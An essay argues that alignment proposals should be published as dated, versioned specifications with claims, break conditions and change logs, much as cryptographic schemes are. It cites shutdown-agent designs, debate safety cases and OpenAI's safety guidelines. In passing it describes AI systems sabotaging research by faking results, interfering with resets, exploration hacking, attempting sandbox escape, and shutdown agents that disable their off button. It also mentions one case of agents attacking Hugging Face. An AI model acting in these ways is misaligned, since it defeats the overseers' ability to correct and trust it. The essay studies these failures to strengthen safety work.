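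AI critics can also give up too early. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against weakened AES, it wouldn't engage with the problem and said "there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. It found a faster attack only after a researcher told it several times to keep looking for something new. During the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another copy made it work. If the researchers had accepted the first answer in either case, they would have mistaken the model's giving up for evidence that the scheme was strong.

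Patches are also becoming easier to produce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks measure. They report that the best methods reduced the failures significantly and also generalised. Generalisation matters here because a system that can try one method after another against the same benchmarks may overfit to them, as Dwork's analyst may overfit to a reused dataset.

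For cryptographic schemes, attacks that are easy to produce probably help the critics more, because a computer can check a practical attack by running it. Fluri and colleagues' system reruns each one against fresh secrets and records whether it succeeds. It can't do this for attacks too large to run, and Anthropic expects the people who check such results to become the bottleneck. A computer has nothing to run when an alignment proposal is written in prose. An AI critic could produce a hundred objections to Christiano's approval-directed agent in an afternoon, and an AI defender could answer them all by evening. People would still have to read both lists and decide which objections were sound and whether the answers all described the same agent.

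## Could alignment proposals be given fixed versions, as ciphers are?

Readers could compare many objections and answers much more easily if all of them referred to the same dated document. Cryptographers already work this way, and an alignment researcher could too, without waiting for the rest of the field. The document could be in ordinary prose.

### What the document would contain

NIST's requirements for ciphers suggest seven parts:

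1. A name and a date. The author leaves the old text online when he publishes a new one.
2. A description complete enough that two readers would build, or analyse, the same thing.
3. The assumptions about the AI, the people supervising it and the world around it.
4. A claim about what the system will or won't do, how capable a system the claim covers, and how often the system may fail.
5. A break condition, which states what a critic has to show to refute the claim.
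6. The known failures, including any that fall outside the claim.
7. A change log that gives the cause of each fault, the change that answers it, and what the change costs.

The description is the hardest part to check, because nobody can run most alignment proposals. Instead of NIST's sample inputs and outputs, an author could describe twenty situations and write down what the system should do in each. Two readers who had seen the description but not his answers would then try to predict them. Wherever the readers disagreed, he had probably left something unspecified. For Christiano's approval-directed agent, one situation in which Hugh wants to consult an auditor would have revealed what was missing.

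NIST opened its public review with a conference where submitters could explain their algorithms and answer questions. An alignment author could similarly take questions for a few weeks and write the answers into the document before fixing its date. If a critic asked then whether Hugh works alone, the author could not change the answer after seeing her counterexample.

### When does a change start a new version?

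NIST decides whether a change to a cipher is small enough to accept. People who write alignment proposals usually have no one who can reject their changes, so they need a rule that depends on which part of the document they change.

A tweak corrects the wording or alters a value that the description already marked as adjustable, without changing the assumptions, the claim or the break condition. Any other change starts a new version. Giving Hugh auditors would start one, because the auditors are a new component and the author must now assume that they catch frauds. Narrowing the claim would also start one, even if the design stayed the same, so that a critic's refutation of the broader claim would still stand.

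An old objection should stand against a new version until the author identifies which step of the objection no longer works. For example, if the new version gives Hugh auditors, the author has to explain why they would notice the concealed fraud. Evidence in the proposal's favour should carry over only if someone shows that it still applies. Both tasks should fall to the author, because he knows what he changed.

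This rule could leave authors with too many bad objections to answer, especially now that AI systems can produce them in bulk. Authors should therefore have to answer an objection only if it names a version, follows the description as written and reaches a result that meets the break condition.

### Two versions of the shutdown agent

The table shows the form filled in for the shutdown agent with a compensating utility term, which Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, and for Holtman's 2019 successor to that design. Neither paper used such a form, so the wording of the break conditions is a reconstruction.

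| Part | Compensating payment (2015) | Holtman's agent (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent takes the action with the highest expected score. If someone presses the button, it receives a payment equal to the difference between running on and shutting down, recalculated for each action. | The payment stays, but the agent's goals are now part of the simulated world. The agent loses 10,000 points if it fails to maintain what it needs for a minimal shutdown. |
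| Assumptions | The agent maximises expected utility, and nothing in the world can alter its goals. | The agent always has a best action that leaves its goals intact, and the rest of the world can't react to which goals it has. |
| Claim | The agent shuts down on command. It is indifferent between two actions if running on would be worth the same after either, however likely each makes a press. | The agent meets Soares and colleagues' five conditions and also stays able to shut down. |
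| Break condition | A situation that fits the assumptions, in which the agent ignores a press or pays to change nothing except its probability | A situation that fits the assumptions, in which the agent violates one of the six conditions |
| Known failures | It lets the button fail to save 1 point, and it builds an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. | It disables the button if that raises production by 1%, and it gives up its payment rule for six free cars. |
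| Change log | A fixed payment became wrong whenever the value of running on changed, so the agent now recalculates it. | The payment gave the agent no reason to prepare for shutdown, so the penalty supplies one. In return, designers must describe what a shutdown requires. |

The 2015 claim needs its seemingly fussy wording because a simpler claim would be false. A natural summary, that the agent will pay nothing to change the chance of a press, fails in the coin example, where the agent would pay almost 100 for an arm that makes a press more likely.

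The compensating reward removes only the agent's interest in the probability of a press, but the arm also changes the expected value of continuing to run. The coin toss is therefore a break under the simple claim and a known failure under the exact one. An author who fills in the form has to choose between these claims before a critic raises the coin toss.

Holtman's second condition has a similar ambiguity. His agent is supposed to have no incentive to prevent a button press, yet it disables the button when doing so happens to produce more cars. He could answer that the agent disables the button only to make more cars. The break condition would have to specify whether that answer is acceptable.

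Holtman's agent counts as a new version because he changed the assumptions and added to the claim. Raising his penalty from 10,000 to 20,000 points would be a tweak if the description marked the number as adjustable. He answered the objection about the neglected button by finding the cause of the neglect and changing it. His answer about agents that build other agents relied on an expectation he had not proved, so that objection would stay open. The coin toss would also stay open until somebody worked through it in Holtman's model and recorded the result.

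### Assumptions that a public challenge could refute

An author can make any claim true by assuming enough. If Christiano's defender assumes that Hugh will notice every fraud Arthur might recommend, then Arthur can't defraud Hugh, but the assumption is hardly weaker than the conclusion.

The cryptographer Moni Naor illustrated this problem with an imaginary conversation in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003). Alice tells Bob that she has invented a signature scheme with very short signatures. She says it is secure provided that nobody who has seen many signatures can produce a new one. Bob wonders whether this assumption is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure.

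Naor proposed ranking assumptions by how easily someone could show they were false. An assumption is falsifiable if a designer can turn it into a public challenge. If the assumption is false, somebody can solve the challenge, and the designer can check the solution.

A typical cryptographic assumption is that no attacker running for at most time t can solve a problem of size n with probability above ε. For example, designers often assume that it is hard to find the two large primes whose product is a given number. They can publish such a number and ask for its factors, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying.

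Publishing a single number isn't quite enough to test the assumption. Suppose the assumption is that at most one in a million such numbers (ε) is easy to factor, but two in a million are. The published number is still almost certainly hard, so the challenge remains unsolved even though the assumption is false. Naor instead proposes publishing a short rule that picks out roughly a million numbers, any one of which the solver may factor. At least one of them is probably easy, and the designer still has only one answer to check.

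He divided falsifiable assumptions into three grades:

- For an efficiently falsifiable assumption, the work of setting and checking the challenge depends on the logarithm of 1/ε. With ε at one in a million, that is about 20 in base 2.
- For a falsifiable assumption, the work may depend on 1/ε itself, which is a million in the same example.
- For a somewhat falsifiable assumption, the designer may have to run the attacker's whole program. Alice's assumption belongs here, because an attacker may choose which messages he sees signed and no published puzzle can respond to his choices.

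Some assumptions don't even reach the lowest grade. One is that any program that produces a certain pair of numbers must in some sense "know" the secret exponent connecting them. A critic can present a program that produces such pairs, but she can't easily prove that no method could extract the exponent from it.

Debate relies on an assumption that researchers can try to state in Naor's way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the human judges have only limited systematic error. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but debaters could learn to exploit a mistake that all the judges tend to make.

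A refutable version must state a number, such as a maximum error rate, and the kind of question it covers. An author might claim that judges who follow a given procedure are wrong about at most 5% of mathematical questions, whatever the debaters say. Organisers could draw 200 questions at random, keep the answers secret and invite outsiders to supply debaters who try to mislead the judges. If the judges' error rate is exactly 5%, they should make about 10 mistakes. If each question is independent, the chance of 30 or more mistakes is below one in a million, so 30 mistakes would refute the claim.

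This assumption is at best somewhat falsifiable, because the organisers have to run every debate with real judges. It is still useful, and Naor hoped that designers would one day base security on falsifiable assumptions about what human users can do.

However, Buhl and colleagues need judges to be reliable on research questions whose answers nobody knows. They acknowledge that good judgement in mathematics might not carry over to other subjects, and that people may have undiscovered biases. Without a known answer, nobody can tell whether a debater fooled the judges. An author could use research questions that an experiment will settle a year later, but some questions will never be settled that way.

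He should therefore list two assumptions: that judges do well where others can check them, and that they do equally well where others can't. Critics could refute the first with a challenge. Even if the judges passed every test, critics would know that there was still very little evidence for the second.

### Formats that already come close

Hubinger, who compared eleven alignment proposals in 2020, suggested in 2021 that researchers write proposals as training stories. A training story has two parts. The training goal describes the kind of model developers want and why it would be safe. The training rationale explains why their method would produce that model rather than another that performs equally well in training.

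Separating the training goal from the training rationale would have helped Hibbard and Yudkowsky. Hibbard kept describing the goal, a machine that recognises human happiness accurately, while Yudkowsky kept asking for the rationale, or why training would produce that machine and not one that likes smiley faces.

*Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* describes an exercise in which someone rewrites a given proposal as a training story. In one story, developers use inspection tools mainly to check that training has not produced "any sort of agentic optimization", and they can halt training if it has. If two people did the exercise separately, differences between their stories would show where the proposal was unclear. But a training story has no break condition or change log, so an author can still rewrite it after each objection.

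Safety cases are more demanding. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have used them.

Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then has its data centre reset. The main danger they examine is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. They make four claims:

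1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps its error rate below a limit.
4. An agent with so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

To illustrate the fourth claim with invented numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, at most 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions. Sabotage fails within a single run, which allows only 10 bad actions, but five coordinated runs would allow the full 50. Buhl and colleagues therefore note that the agent might interfere with the resets.

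They call a recorded objection of this kind a defeater and number each one. One defeater is an old problem that has come back. The prover-estimator protocol leaves out cross-examination, so a debater may again be able to define one word differently in different parts of an argument. A rule that carried old objections forward would have kept this one on the list from the start.

Buhl and colleagues are also unusually open about the evidence their sketch lacks. They left some evidence boxes blank, including the one for the stability assumption and one concerning exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. They think exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, but call that view "mostly a hunch". They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

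The sketch doesn't specify the error rate or the number of bad actions needed for sabotage, which are two of its most important numbers. It was also planned around a debate protocol that was not yet public, though the argument was expected to work with other protocols. A developer who changed the protocol would have to recheck every defeater.

OpenAI has since proposed similar documents for real systems. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

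Several of the guidelines correspond to parts of the form. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that these include written dissents before a run, a list of remaining risks, and a root-cause investigation of each incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would store records of agents' actions where nobody could alter them. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any one of them could veto the run.

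These rules would give OpenAI a good change log, but its own managers would decide whether the evidence was sufficient. The guidelines also cover only training, and OpenAI expects to revise them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also said that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on isolating its models. A safety case for a training run could therefore succeed because the model is isolated, without showing that any alignment method works.

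### Where the comparison with ciphers is weakest

Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of a break, unlike cryptographers, who know what a forged signature is. OpenAI's guidelines have already led to a disagreement about what counts as one. The blogger thezvi thinks a misalignment incident has occurred as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it.

Researchers can avoid part of this disagreement by stating separate claims. If a model tries to escape and the sandbox holds, the attempt refutes a claim that the model won't try to escape, but not the claim that the sandbox contains it. Each author has to define a break only for his own claim, as LEDAkem's designers did when they excluded one kind of attacker. Exact definitions can also develop gradually. Naor wrote in 2003 that cryptographers had made great progress over the previous twenty years in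 defining what a good system is. An author may still choose a uselessly weak claim, but readers will be able to see that he has.

A more serious difficulty is that critics can't safely demonstrate many of the failures that matter, and some could occur only in systems that nobody has built. Cryptographers accept breaks that nobody can carry out, as they did with HAWK-512 after critics ran the same attack on the smaller HAWK-256.

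Alignment researchers could likewise study small models, or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Buhl and colleagues recommend this for exploration hacking. But cryptographers have a formula for extrapolating from HAWK-256 to HAWK-512, and nobody has one for extrapolating an alignment failure from a small model to a superintelligence. A claim about a method is false if the method fails on a small model the claim covers, but people learn much less about larger models if the method works there.

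Tests can themselves cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. For the most dangerous failures, critics will have to argue from a written description of the proposal, which is another reason to make that description exact.

Unlike a published cipher, trained systems also keep changing. Buhl and colleagues' agent would go on learning as it worked. An author can deal with some of this by fixing the training procedure and making a claim about every model it produces, as Buhl and colleagues do when they limit the error rate. But they acknowledge that further training could make the agent more capable, so that it needed fewer bad actions to succeed. In the example with invented numbers, if the agent needed 10 bad actions instead of 50, it could sabotage the research in a single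 run.

A claim about a changing system therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a capability score above which it no longer holds. OpenAI has suggested a similar rule, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

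No organisation sets standards for alignment as NIST does for encryption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would have no government oversight. The companies would help set the standards for their own products. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta opposes industry-wide coordination.

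The US government already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but ETV Bharat reports doubts in the industry about its expertise and funding. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the center evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not "approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The same month, the essay *What Should Be Done* criticized the government for restricting the release of new models when nobody, including its own officials, seemed to know what standard a company had to meet.

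Researchers can do a good deal without such a body. Merkle kept two versions of his cipher apart by offering a separate wager on each, and the Alignment Research Center required contest entrants to answer every counterexample it had listed. Journals and prize organisers could refuse to consider an undated proposal. But under these arrangements nobody has the authority to reject a patch. An author who judges his own changes will be tempted to call them all tweaks, and version numbers alone won't stop him. Anthropic numbers each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company can change the contents at any time.

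Finally, a researcher who makes an idea precise too early may settle on the wrong problem, as Harms did with his formula for a person's power over an AI. An exact claim can also lead researchers to spend years on whatever is easiest to state. Christiano defends his informal stories partly by arguing that modern cryptography began the same way.

But Harms found his mistake because the formula was precise enough to be shown wrong, and he could then warn others about it. The form doesn't require a formula. A researcher with a promising hunch could date it, list the failures he knows about and write "none yet" beside the claim. Critics would then know not to spend a month trying to break it, and nobody could later cite the lack of criticism as evidence that it works.
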